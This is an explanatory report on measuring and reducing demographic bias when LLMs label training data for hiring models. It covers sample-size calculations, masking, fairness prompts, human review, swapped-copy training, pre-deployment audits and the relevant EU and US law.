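Paired texts need far fewer, because everything except the identity cue stays the same. If a share $d$ of pairs change label and the net difference is $\delta$, the number of pairs is

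$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*, a study of cancer patients in Nairobi. If 5% of pairs change label, 3.5% in favour of men and 1.5% in favour of women, the formula gives a sample size of about 980 pairs. That figure assumes the ordinary version of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results. According to *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the mid-p version needs at most about three more pairs, but the exact conditional version has considerably less power.

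Amplification is also partly a paired comparison, since the LLM and the trained model label the same people. What matters is how often they disagree. The recruitment model described earlier differed from its LLM on 11.4% of labels. At that rate, the sample for detecting 2 points of amplification is

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{0.114 + 0.114}{0.02^2} \approx 4{,}500$$

people per group. The same reasoning applies to inherited bias, but the LLM may disagree with recruiters more often than with a model trained to copy it.

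| To detect 2 points of | Assumption | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Group gap in one set of labels | About 40% are "suitable" | 9,400 people per group |
| Amplification | Model and LLM disagree on 11.4% | 4,500 people per group |
| Inherited bias | LLM and recruiters disagree on 20% | 7,800 people per group |
| Effect of one identity cue | 5% of pairs change label | 980 pairs |

Of these, only inherited bias requires human labels to measure. At the 8.3 cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid for short comments, 15,600 labels would cost about $1,300, though job applications would cost more because a recruiter would take longer to judge each one. A larger gap is much cheaper to detect, because a gap twice as large requires only a quarter of the sample.

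These numbers assume groups of equal size. If a fifth of the applicants are 50 or over, detecting a 2-point age gap takes a random sample of about 29,400 applications, including about 5,900 from older people. Sampling the two age groups equally reduces the total to 18,800.

In a very small group, even the largest possible gap may not be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates the smallest disparity that a test can detect in a group of a given size. For example, if a model rejects 60% of all applicants, it would reject everyone in a group of five by chance about 8% of the time, so even that result wouldn't be significant evidence of bias at the 5% threshold.

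The same difference in points can also be easier to detect when the rates are low. Detecting a gap between error rates of 1% and 3% takes about 760 people per group, compared with 9,400 for rates of 39% and 41%. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes measuring bias by the sample size needed to detect it, so a bias that takes more people to detect counts as smaller. That makes sense for rare errors, since a rate of 3% is three times a rate of 1%. But a gap that takes a large sample to find can still do harm, since a 2-point gap affects 2,000 people in every 100,000.

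### Why the test set needs human labels

If the LLM annotator also supplies the reference labels, $R$ equals $L$ and inherited bias is zero by definition, so a trained model that copies every prejudice in its labels would pass the test. Using a second LLM for the reference labels helps only if its biases are different. They may not be, since all 19 models in Törnberg's audit were less likely to call AAVE texts professional.

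In *GPT is Not an Annotator*, Felkner, Thompson and May (2024) tested whether an LLM could replace people in building a bias test. They used surveys in which LGBTQ+ and Jewish people described the stereotypes they face. Human annotators picked out each stereotype and turned it into pairs of sentences, one about the stereotyped group and one about another group. The resulting test measures how often a language model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about the stereotyped group. The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo pick out the stereotypes from the same survey answers, prompting it once for each stereotype the human annotators had found.

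Fewer than half of the LLM's extractions were correct. About 31% of those from the LGBTQ+ survey and nearly 20% of those from the Jewish survey were stereotypes that the respondent hadn't mentioned. Many repeated the same few familiar stereotypes, so the LLM's associations had replaced the respondents' experiences. For lesbians, 29% of the extractions meant the opposite of the answer. Some described women who had reported harassment as harassers.

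Felkner and colleagues then scored 20 language models on both versions of each test. The GPT version's scores accounted for 73% of the variation in the human version's scores for antisemitism, 14% for anti-LGBTQ+ bias, and 0% for bias against lesbians. A developer using the GPT version would have learned almost nothing about which models were biased against lesbians.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is now obsolete, and today's LLMs would probably make far fewer mistakes, but even a more accurate LLM wouldn't be an independent check on its own labels. Extracting a stereotype from a survey answer is also a different task from labelling an application, and the study didn't test age bias or compare women with men.

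### When the reference labels are biased

Biased human labels can distort the test too. Suppose that in the hiring example equal shares of men and women are suitable, but the recruiters share the LLM's prejudice and accept 42% of men and 38% of women. Then $R$ is 4 points, so inherited bias appears to be zero, and the trained model's total excess appears to be 4 points instead of 8. Amplification is still 4 points, because it equals $T - L$, which doesn't depend on $R$.

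Measures based on errors can overstate or understate bias when the labels are wrong. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that outline parts of images, including celebrity photographs. The researchers deliberately corrupted labels, then compared the true accuracy gap between groups with the gap measured using the corrupted labels. When they raised the corruption level from 50% to 75%, the true gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points, but the measured gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0, so a developer without the correct labels would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

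In *False Confidence* (2026), a study of neck scans, machine-made reference labels made trivial differences look important. A model's predictions showed no significant group differences in 63 tests when compared with experts' outlines, but showed 11 when compared with outlines from another model. The machine-made outlines contained less random variation, so smaller differences became significant. One was an age gap of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, with every age group above 97. A test should therefore report the size of each gap as well as its significance.

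In hiring, nobody has perfect reference labels, so researchers can calculate $R$ separately for different groups of recruiters. If women's verdicts give a gender gap of zero and men's give a gap of 4 points, the LLM's 4-point gap contains 4 points of inherited bias when measured against the women's verdicts and none when measured against the men's. Reporting both figures shows how much the result depends on who supplied the labels.

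## Do masking, instructions and human review remove the bias?

Masking, instructions and human review each remove only part of the bias at best. Masking stops an LLM annotator from reacting to a name or pronoun, but the rest of a résumé still suggests the applicant's gender and usually their age. Asking LLMs to be neutral reportedly had almost no effect on gender bias in the PNAS study of November 2026, *Automating inequality?*. Human reviewers tend to accept an LLM's labels, including the wrong ones. Developers can also change the training data so that a name no longer predicts the label, though the evidence for this is old.

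### Masking names and pronouns

Masking means deleting identity cues from a text before the LLM annotator sees it. How much this helps depends on how much of the bias comes from the deleted cue. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 LLMs choose between a man and a woman for 12 favourable outcomes, such as a promotion or a mortgage. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped. When the documents included both a name and a separate gender field, the LLMs chose the woman 56.4% of the time. When Rozado deleted the field but kept the names, they chose her 54.1% of the time. In a similar experiment on ethnicity, the gap between groups was already tiny, and deleting the ethnicity field was enough to remove it.

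*Bias in Bios* (2019) went further by deleting first names as well as gendered pronouns. The study trained classifiers to work out people's occupations from their biographies, and measured the share of women and men in each occupation whom the classifier recognised. Masking narrowed the gap between these shares without lowering overall accuracy. Some of the gap remained, and it was related to how many women already worked in the occupation. To see why that matters, suppose women are 20% of surgeons, and a classifier recognises 60% of the women and 75% of the men. Women then make up only

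$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.60}{0.2 \times 0.60 + 0.8 \times 0.75} = 16.7\%$$

of the surgeons it finds. A recruiter who searched for surgeons with this classifier would see even fewer women than the profession contains.

### Gender signals that survive masking

*Automating inequality?* removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender from résumés that LLMs had written, then trained a classifier to tell whether each résumé had been written for a man or a woman. According to Antipov, the classifier was right 81% of the time, using only the wording and the qualities that the résumé emphasised. Guessing would be right about half the time. Bot Mutiny points out that the figure comes from experimental texts and doesn't show how often an employer could identify a real applicant's gender.

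A rough calculation shows how much bias could get past masking. Suppose an LLM annotator guesses gender as well as this classifier does, is equally accurate for both genders, and takes $d$ points off everyone it believes to be a woman. It then marks down 81% of women and 19% of men, which leaves a gap of

$$(0.81 - 0.19)\,d = 0.62\,d$$

so a 4-point penalty would still produce a gap of about 2.5 points. Nobody has shown that LLM annotators make such guesses, but they don't need to. An LLM that values leadership above helpfulness will give lower scores to résumés that stress helpfulness, as the LLM-written ones for women did. In the 2024 version of the project, Elass and colleagues reported that bias against women increased when LLMs both wrote and screened the applications.

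Human-written résumés contain gender signals too. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) trained models to predict applicants' self-reported gender from 709,000 résumés sent to IT firms, and found a significant amount of gender information. Deleting the words that best predicted gender removed much of it, but deleting too many made a résumé-screening model perform worse, presumably because some of those words also described qualifications. They also tried removing the gender component from the embeddings, which would have left the text intact, but this didn't hide applicants' gender effectively.

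Human readers may pick up similar signals. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites research suggesting that employers infer gender from the language of anonymous résumés. Masking works even less well for dialect, because dialect appears throughout a text.

### Masking age

None of these studies tested masking age, but it is probably harder than masking gender. Someone who graduated in 1988 at 22 is now about 60. If a firm deletes the graduation year, a first job in 1989 still suggests the same age. If it deletes all the dates, the résumé may still mention 35 years of experience or software that fell out of use in the 1990s. Experience is also relevant to most jobs, so the trade-off that Parasurama and Sedoc found for gender is likely to be worse for age.

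One compromise is to replace the length of a career with a category such as "ten or more years of relevant experience". This would make a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old look alike, but a 25-year-old would still stand out. It would also discard useful information for a job that needs 25 years of experience.

### Testing a masked annotator

A paired-text test can't show whether masking has worked. If two applications differ only in the name, deleting the name makes them identical, and any remaining difference between their labels is random. The masked annotator will pass whatever it does with the rest of the text. Developers need to check group gaps and error rates against reference labels on real applications, and make sure accuracy hasn't fallen. This requires keeping a separate record of each applicant's gender and age.

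The trained model needs the same masking as the LLM annotator. Suppose the LLM never sees names but gives women's applications slightly lower labels because of how they are worded. If developers then train the small model on the unmasked applications, women's names will predict lower labels, and the model can learn to penalise the names.

If the labels are choices between two people, their order also matters. Most of the LLMs that Rozado tested tended to prefer whichever candidate came first when the outcome was favourable. Masking doesn't change this, so each pair should go to the LLM in both orders.

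### Telling the LLM to be fair

An instruction such as "ignore the applicant's gender" is easy to add. Carrasco Farré, the professor who commented on *Automating inequality?* for SMC España, says in his experience many companies rely on instructions like this.

The researchers tested two kinds of instruction. Antipov and Carrasco Farré report that asking the LLMs to be neutral changed almost nothing. Bot Mutiny, relying on Bocconi University's summary, says more mildly that much of the bias remained. Asking the LLMs to favour women overcorrected the bias. Antipov reports that it inflated women's scores in every kind of occupation, and Carrasco Farré puts the overcorrection at more than 20% of the score.

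That is over seven times the 2.7% penalty that women faced in occupations with very few women. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply to a firm that shortlists the top-scoring tenth. Men's scores average 70, and both groups' scores have a standard deviation of 10. If women score 2.7% lower on average, about 8% of them are shortlisted, compared with 12% of men. If women score 20% higher on average, about 19% of them are shortlisted, compared with 1% of men.

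A milder request to favour women wouldn't solve the problem either, because it would also add to the advantage women already had in female-dominated occupations. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which also investigated prompts as a remedy, found that an LLM was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé. A developer who assumed that women were at a disadvantage and told the model to favour them would make this bias worse.

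More specific instructions might work better. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) told Llama 3.3 70B to suggest careers using only a person's demonstrated experience and skills, and not to rely on gender stereotypes. The model then wrote 800 career plans from biographies that were identical except for the name and pronouns. Sentences that a classifier identified as describing independent or ambitious behaviour made up 61.0% of the plans for men and 59.1% of those for women, which was not a significant difference. When the researchers told the model to follow stereotypes, the figures were 63.1% and 28.8%.

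This shows that a prompt can easily create gender bias, but not that the neutral prompt removed any. The researchers didn't test a prompt that didn't mention gender, and the model might have treated men and women just as evenly with one. Writing a career plan is also a different task from labelling one. For race and dialect, some prompts have backfired. For example, mentioning AAVE led LLMs to put more AAVE tweets in harmful categories.

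The simplest way to test an instruction is to label the same paired texts with and without it, then compare the gaps within each occupation, since an average across occupations can hide them. An instruction might make the LLM stricter or more generous with everybody, so the developers should also check how many people pass the cut-off.

### Having people review the labels

In human review, people see the LLM's label and decide whether to keep it. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) collected 7,000 labels from 350 crowd workers on tasks with more than one reasonable answer. They compared workers who saw an LLM's suggestions with workers who didn't, using two LLMs and two datasets.

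The LLM's suggestions didn't make people faster, but they did make them more confident in their work. People strongly tended to adopt the suggestions, which significantly changed how often they chose each label. Using these labels to evaluate the LLM significantly raised its measured performance. The experiment didn't compare social groups, but if an LLM treats groups differently, the same tendency to adopt its suggestions would carry that difference into the reviewed labels.

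Let $h$ be the group gap if people label without help, $l$ the gap in the LLM's labels, and $\alpha$ the share of disagreements in which the reviewer accepts the LLM's label. If $\alpha$ is the same for every group and every kind of error, then

$$\text{gap after review} = h + \alpha\,(l - h)$$

In the opening hiring example, the recruiters' own verdicts had no age gap, while the LLM's labels had a 15-point gap. If recruiters accepted the LLM's label in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, the gap after review would be 7.5 points. Their agreement with the LLM would rise from 92.8% to 96.4%, so the firm would overestimate the LLM's accuracy.

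Reviewers may also be worse at correcting some errors than others. Suppose they overturned a quarter of the wrong rejections of older applicants but half of all other errors. Review would then remove only a quarter of the bias, leaving a gap of about 11 points.

The experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much people follow a biased LLM, although the task was writing rather than labelling. They asked 123 students to write a career plan, either without help or with one of the two versions of Llama.

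| Who wrote the plans | Gap in independent or ambitious language, men minus women |
|---|---|
| Students without an LLM | 11.7 points |
| Students with the neutral LLM | 3.2 |
| Students with the biased LLM | 24.2 |
| The biased LLM alone | 34.3 |

Applied to these figures, the formula gives

$$\alpha = \frac{24.2 - 11.7}{34.3 - 11.7} \approx 0.55$$

so the students moved a little over half of the way from their own gap to the LLM's. The estimate is imprecise because each combination of gender and condition had only about 20 essays. For the same reason, the lower gap with the neutral LLM doesn't prove that it made students less biased. An LLM also has far more influence on a text it helps to draft than on a label that someone merely checks.

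Hossain and colleagues cite Wilson and colleagues (2025), among others, as evidence that LLM-written text can change opinions, hiring decisions and political judgements without people noticing. They also describe a German experiment in which students who wrote peer reviews with an LLM showed no gender bias, but the LLM's suggestions had no measurable bias to pass on.

Review can still catch obvious mistakes, such as a label that belongs to a different applicant. A firm can test whether it also reduces bias by hiding the LLM's label from reviewers for a random share of the applications and comparing the gaps between groups with and without it. If the gap is larger when reviewers see the LLM's label, they are probably following it. Blind labelling shouldn't take much longer, because the LLM's suggestions saved no time in the experiment. The blind labels can also serve as reference labels, or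 as the human sample for the statistical correction described earlier.

### Training on swapped copies

Developers can also try to stop the trained model from learning the bias. They copy each text in the training data, swap the identity cue in the copy and give it the same label as the original. If an application appears once under "Emily" and once under "Jake", and both versions are labelled "suitable", the name no longer helps to predict the label.

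Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, tested a version of this while distilling GPT-2 into a smaller student model. They used a dictionary to swap gendered words such as "she" and "father" in the training text. They also combined the teacher's predictions for the original and swapped text. To measure bias, they had the models complete sentences about professions, then counted how many completions used mainly male words and how many used mainly female words. They divided the smaller count by the larger, so a score of 1 means the counts were equal.

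| Model | Average balance |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.561 |
| Student, ordinary training | 0.492 |
| Student, combined predictions | 0.565 |
| Student, swapped copies | 0.748 |
| Student, both changes | 0.901 |

With ordinary training, the student was less balanced than its teacher. Swapped copies improved the balance much more than combined predictions did, and using both worked best. The student became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

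However, when the researchers trained the improved models to classify biographies by occupation, the classifications were no fairer. So starting from a less biased base model may not be enough, and the swapped copies probably have to go into the labelled dataset. GPT-2 is also very small and old by current standards, and none of the more recent studies discussed here tested swapped copies with labels from a current LLM.

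The result also depends on where the shared label comes from. The cheapest method is to reuse the label that the LLM gave the original text, but this leaves some of the bias in the data. Suppose an LLM accepts 42% of men and 38% of women, and only the names cause the difference. After swapping, both sets of names have an acceptance rate of 40%. But the applications that women wrote still have a rate of 38%, even though half of the copies now have a man's name. If the wording reveals the original gender 81% of the time, the trained model can learn to use the wording instead. Its average probabilities for men and women would then differ by about

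$$0.62^2 \times 4 \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

The 0.62 appears twice because the wording indicates gender imperfectly, both when the model learns the pattern and when it applies that pattern to new people.

Having the LLM label both versions avoids this problem. If it gives Emily's application a 0.62 probability of being suitable and Jake's otherwise identical one 0.70, both copies get the average, 0.66, as a soft label. This doubles the cost of labelling and removes only the effect of the name. A penalty for career breaks would lower both probabilities, and therefore the average.

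Giving both copies the same label also assumes that the swapped detail is irrelevant to the task. This is usually reasonable for a name on a job application, but a patient's sex can affect how urgent a symptom is. Age is harder to swap because changing the graduation year on a résumé also changes how much experience it implies.

Word swaps also introduce mistakes. Gupta and colleagues checked some of their swaps by hand and found 96% correct. At a similar error rate, swapping words in a dataset of 20,000 applications would produce about 800 faulty copies.

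After training on swapped copies, developers should run a paired-text test with names that weren't on the swap list, in case the model has learned to ignore only the names on that list. They also need to measure the group gap on real, unaltered applications, where wording and career history can still affect the label.

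## What should be checked before such a model is deployed?

Bias can enter through the LLM annotator's labels, the trained model and the final decision, so a firm should check each of them in that order. Checking the labels first also saves money, because a faulty prompt costs much less to fix before the LLM has labelled 20,000 applications. The law requires less than this. New York City's rules on hiring software and US age discrimination law set no standard for training labels, and the European Union's standard won't apply to hiring software until December 2027.

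### Test the LLM annotator on the real task

The first check is a paired-text test with the LLM version, prompt and settings that the firm will use for labelling. Results from another task are a poor guide. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) scored eight LLMs for fairness on 12 datasets. Claude 4 and o4-mini tied for the best score on recruitment, where the test covered gender and ethnicity, but had the worst scores on European Court of Human Rights cases, where it covered gender, age and the country involved. The two tests used different measures, so the sizes of the scores aren't comparable, but a firm that picked its LLM from the court results would have ruled out the two best for recruitment.

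If the labels don't change, the LLM may have missed the cue. Gaebler and colleagues checked for this by asking their models to state the race and gender of each invented applicant. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time.

The LLM annotator fails the test if its labels favour one group by more than chance would explain. For example, it might accept otherwise identical applications 3 percentage points less often when the graduation year is 1988 instead of 2008. The firm can then hide the cue from both the LLM and the trained model, average the labels for the two versions, or try another LLM. It has to repeat the test after any change, because the change may not remove the bias. When Gaebler and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to follow US anti-discrimination guidelines, the race and gender differences persisted.

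### Compare its labels with people's, group by group

The firm needs people who haven't seen the LLM's labels to label a random sample from each group. This is to catch errors that the paired-text test misses, such as a penalty for outdated job titles. The firm should compare error rates between groups, separately for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The LLM in the opening example wrongly rejected 30% of suitable older applicants and 4% of suitable younger ones, which is a clear failure.

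The next step is to read the errors. If most of the rejected older applicants have outdated job titles, the prompt can list the modern equivalents. If there's no visible pattern, people may have to label that group's applications themselves. The firm should test any new prompt on a fresh sample, because a prompt written to fix 30 known errors may not fix others.

Sometimes the problem is the human labels. If older and younger recruiters disagree about the same applications, no prompt can make the LLM agree with both groups, and the firm has to decide what "suitable" means before it labels more applications.

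### Count missing labels by group

LLMs sometimes refuse to answer, or answer in a form that the firm's software can't read. Suppose this happens for 4% of applicants under 50 and 12% of those aged 50 and over, and half of the affected applicants in each group were suitable. If the software records a missing label as "unsuitable", it wrongly rejects 2% of the younger group and 6% of the older group. Missing labels alone then create a 4-point age gap in wrongful rejections. Dropping the affected applications instead leaves the trained model with few examples of whatever caused the refusals, such as a mention of illness.

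A check for missing labels has to come before any step that drops them or fills them in. A large difference between groups in the share of missing labels is a failure, and the raw answers usually show the cause. A retry or a simpler answer format should fix most formatting errors. When the LLM refuses to answer, it's safer to have people supply the labels than to press it for an answer. In the study of North Carolina voters, a prompt that made Claude Haiku 4.5 label more people's race added about twice as many wrong labels as correct ones.

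### Test the trained model

Once the labels pass, the firm trains its model and tests it on new applications that both the LLM and people have labelled. Subtracting the group gaps, as described earlier, separates inherited bias from amplification. If most of the gap is inherited, the firm has to correct the labels, because retraining on the same ones will reproduce it. If the model added the gap, the firm can try another base model, more training examples or a different cut-off, and should compare several training runs before deciding the change worked.

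A smaller gap in error rates between groups isn't always an improvement. Suppose a model rejects 10% of suitable men and 18% of suitable women, and after retraining it rejects 18% of both. The gap has disappeared, but only because the model now rejects more suitable men. Comparing each group's error rate before and after retraining would reveal this.

### Test the whole decision, including the cut-off

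A firm rarely acts on the trained model's output alone. It may rank applicants, reject some with a screening question and pass the rest to a recruiter. The choice of cut-off can also reverse which group passes more often. Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching posts from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and when a 3 was enough, the pass rates were almost equal. An auditor who looked at only one cut-off would have missed the reversal, though the estimates were imprecise and real differences between applicants could explain some of the gaps.

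New York City's method for auditing scores has this weakness. Under the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor compares how often each group scores above the median. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and women's average score is a fifth of a standard deviation lower.

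| Cut-off | Men above it | Women above it | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 54.0% | 46.0% | 0.85 |
| Top 10% | 11.7% | 8.3% | 0.70 |

An employer that shortlists the top tenth of applicants could publish the figure of 0.85 even though women are 30% less likely than men to make the shortlist.

If a gap appears only near the cut-off, the firm can lengthen the shortlist, or treat close scores as ties and have recruiters judge those applicants without seeing the scores. A US employer can't set a lower cut-off for women, because the Civil Rights Act bans different cut-offs by sex or race on employment tests.

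The firm should also count how many people from each group enter the process and how many reach the end. If a screening question removes everyone with a two-year career break, it will remove more women than men before the model scores anyone, and no test of the model can detect that.

### Repeat the checks when something changes

If the firm changes its LLM annotator, the next batch of labels will change, even though the trained model won't. The firm should run the first three checks on the new LLM or prompt before combining its labels with the old ones. Otherwise, it may train one model on labels with opposite biases. This is a realistic risk, since GPT 5.4's pay suggestions favoured women in a test where five other LLMs favoured men.

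Changes in who applies can create a gap even if the software stays the same. The training data for a model built on office job applications may not have included the career paths of older warehouse workers. When the firm enters a new country or occupation, it needs to collect new human labels and retest both the trained model and the whole decision.

It also helps to keep a fixed set of texts and rerun it after every change. If the gap on those texts changes by more than it varies between repeated runs of the old version, the firm can go back to the old version while it looks for the cause. An annual audit isn't enough, because a firm that changed its LLM a month after the audit could use the new labels for eleven months without a check.

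### Why averages aren't enough

Opposite biases can cancel out, as in this invented example with four groups of equal size. The figures are acceptance rates for equally qualified applicants.

| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 45% | 35% | 40% |
| 50 and over | 35% | 45% | 40% |
| Everyone | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Gender and age should be audited together, because separate audits can both find no gap even when older women are 10 points behind older men and younger men are 10 points behind younger women. GPT-4o mini's résumé scores had a similar pattern, favouring women among young applicants and men among older ones.

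Comparing only two age groups may miss a bias that rises and then falls with age. Results should also be reported separately for each occupation, because LLMs may penalise women in some jobs and men in others. For other kinds of text, results should be separated by topic. A hate speech classifier, for example, might treat two groups' posts alike when they are about sport but differently when they are about religion.

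Splitting the results by occupation can also show that a model with an overall gender gap accepts men and women at the same rate within each job. Suppose it accepts 60% of applicants for one job and 20% for another, with no gender gap in either. If 80% of men apply for the first job and 80% of women for the second, the overall acceptance rates are 52% for men and 28% for women. The 24-point gap comes entirely from which jobs people applied for.

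However, the groups soon become tiny. Four age bands, two genders and ten occupations make 80 groups, so 2,000 human-labelled applications would provide only 25 per group. With 80 comparisons at the 5% threshold, about four would look significant by chance. It's better to choose a few important comparisons in advance and combine similar occupations, such as those with few women. Paired texts need no human labels, so they can cover the finer divisions.

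### When age or gender isn't recorded

The simplest solution is to ask applicants for their sex and race on a voluntary form that neither the recruiters nor the models see. Some people will leave it blank, and they may differ from those who answer, so the firm should report how many did so and how often it accepted them. In an invented example in the New York rule, 250 people had an unknown sex or race, about 9% of everyone assessed.

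Guessing people's groups from names or dates is much less reliable. A graduation year makes someone who finished a degree at 40 look almost 20 years younger, and it gives no estimate for people without a degree. As the voter study found, wrong group labels usually shrink the measured gap between groups, so a biased model may look fair. New York City doesn't allow inferred demographic data in its audits, according to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

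A firm with no records can still run paired-text tests, because it chooses the name or graduation year itself. To measure errors about real people, it could recruit volunteers who state their age and gender and let the firm use their résumés as test data.

In the EU, age and gender are ordinary personal data, so a firm must follow privacy law but needs no special exemption to use them. Data on ethnicity and health have stronger protection. A new Article 4a of the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets firms use such data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The firm may use them only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias, if not before.

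### Why a single pass mark isn't enough

The best-known pass mark is the US four-fifths rule. It treats a selection process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. In the earlier example, the trained model labelled 37% of women and 45% of men suitable, so the ratio is

$$\frac{37}{45} = 0.82$$

The model passes, even though its acceptance rate is 8 percentage points lower for women than for men and equal shares of both are suitable according to the reference labels. With acceptance rates of 4% for women and 12% for men, the same gap would give a ratio of 0.33 and fail badly. Rates of 3% and 4% would also fail, with a ratio of 0.75, although the gap is only one point.

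The whole process can fail even if each stage passes. If the model and then the recruiters each select women at 0.82 times the rate for men, the overall ratio is 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67.

The ratio also doesn't account for sample size. In the New York rule's example, women's selection rate is 0.979 times men's, but combining sex with race reveals larger differences. Native American women have a ratio of 0.789 compared with White men, which fails. That figure is based on only 17 women, 7 of whom the tool selected, and one more selection would have raised it to 0.90. Black men pass at 0.806, but their 10-point gap from White men is based on 226 Black men and is statistically significant on an ordinary test. The evidence of a real difference is therefore stronger for the group that passes. The rule also lets the auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as these 17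 women.

A model can be biased even when the ratio is 1. If 50% of women and 40% of men were suitable, and the model accepted 40% of each group, it would reject at least a fifth of the suitable women.

Before testing, a firm should set separate limits for the gap in points, the ratio and each group's error rates. It also needs a confidence interval for each result. If the estimated age gap could be anywhere from 12 points in favour of older applicants to 15 points against them, the test hasn't shown that the model is fair, and the firm needs more data.

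### What to document

Without records, nobody can repeat the tests or trace a biased decision back to the labels.

| Record | What to include |
|---|---|
| LLM | Exact version and the dates when it labelled the data |
| Prompt | Full text, definitions of the labels, number and order of items in each prompt |
| Settings | Temperature (which controls randomness), number of runs, any voting between runs, any masking |
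| Refusals | Number and cause for each group, and what replaced the missing labels |
| Human sample | How the firm chose the texts, the labellers' ages and genders, whether they saw the LLM's labels, how often they agreed |
| Results by group | Number of people, selection rates, both error rates and confidence intervals for the LLM, the trained model and the final decision |

The firm should keep the LLM's raw answers as well as the cleaned labels, and record both failed and passed tests. If the provider later withdraws the LLM, the stored answers will be the only way to examine how it labelled people.

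The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the documents the EU requires for high-risk systems, and it is a useful guide even where it isn't compulsory. It covers labelling procedures, the origin of the training data, tools from other companies, signed and dated test reports, and accuracy for specific groups. It doesn't mention prompts, but a description of LLM labelling would be incomplete without them. Small and medium-sized firms may give the same information in a simpler form.

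### What the law requires

| Law | When it applies | Groups | Duties about training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | From 2 December 2027 for hiring | All groups protected by EU discrimination law, including by age and sex | Examine the data for bias and reduce it |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Sex, race and ethnicity, and their combinations, but not age | None |
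| US Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Already in force | People aged 40 and over | None |

Of the three, only the EU law deals directly with labels. The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 10* covers training, validation and test data, and requires developers to manage steps such as annotation and labelling properly. They must look for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures to prevent or reduce them. The data must be representative and as free of errors as possible. These duties apply whether a person or an LLM assigned the labels. But Article 10 sets no maximum gap and doesn't require a human-labelled sample.

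Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, covering how firms manage quality, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

Article 10 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include software for recruitment, marking exams and emergency triage, but not ordinary moderation of social media comments. Article 10 would therefore usually not cover a hate speech classifier that wrongly flags posts in African American Vernacular English.

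The rules for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. A private firm that starts using a hiring model before that date is exempt unless it later makes significant changes to the model's design. It's debatable whether retraining the model on a new LLM's labels would count.

New York's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses a hiring tool. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants who live in the city. The audit examines which applicants the tool selects or how it scores them, so the auditor doesn't have to examine the training labels. A model with the 15-point age gap from the opening example could have a perfect audit. The law requires no action after a bad result, although other city rules prohibit discrimination,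 including by age.

The law applies only when an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they are covered, and Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of just 19 published audits in the first six months. The law firm WilmerHale, in its alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), expects more aggressive enforcement by the city agency responsible and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

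The Age Discrimination in Employment Act bans employers with 20 or more workers from rejecting people because they are 40 or older. It doesn't require a bias audit. In 2005 the Supreme Court accepted that a policy can break this law by harming older workers unintentionally, but an employer can defend the policy by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have since ruled that job applicants can't bring claims of unintentional discrimination under the Act. The federal guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule don't cover age.

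The Act does affect how a US firm should split its results. Comparing applicants under 50 with those 50 and over groups people in their forties, whom the law protects, with people in their twenties. A US audit needs a boundary at 40. It also needs narrower bands above that age, because a model could treat people of 45 well and people of 62 badly.
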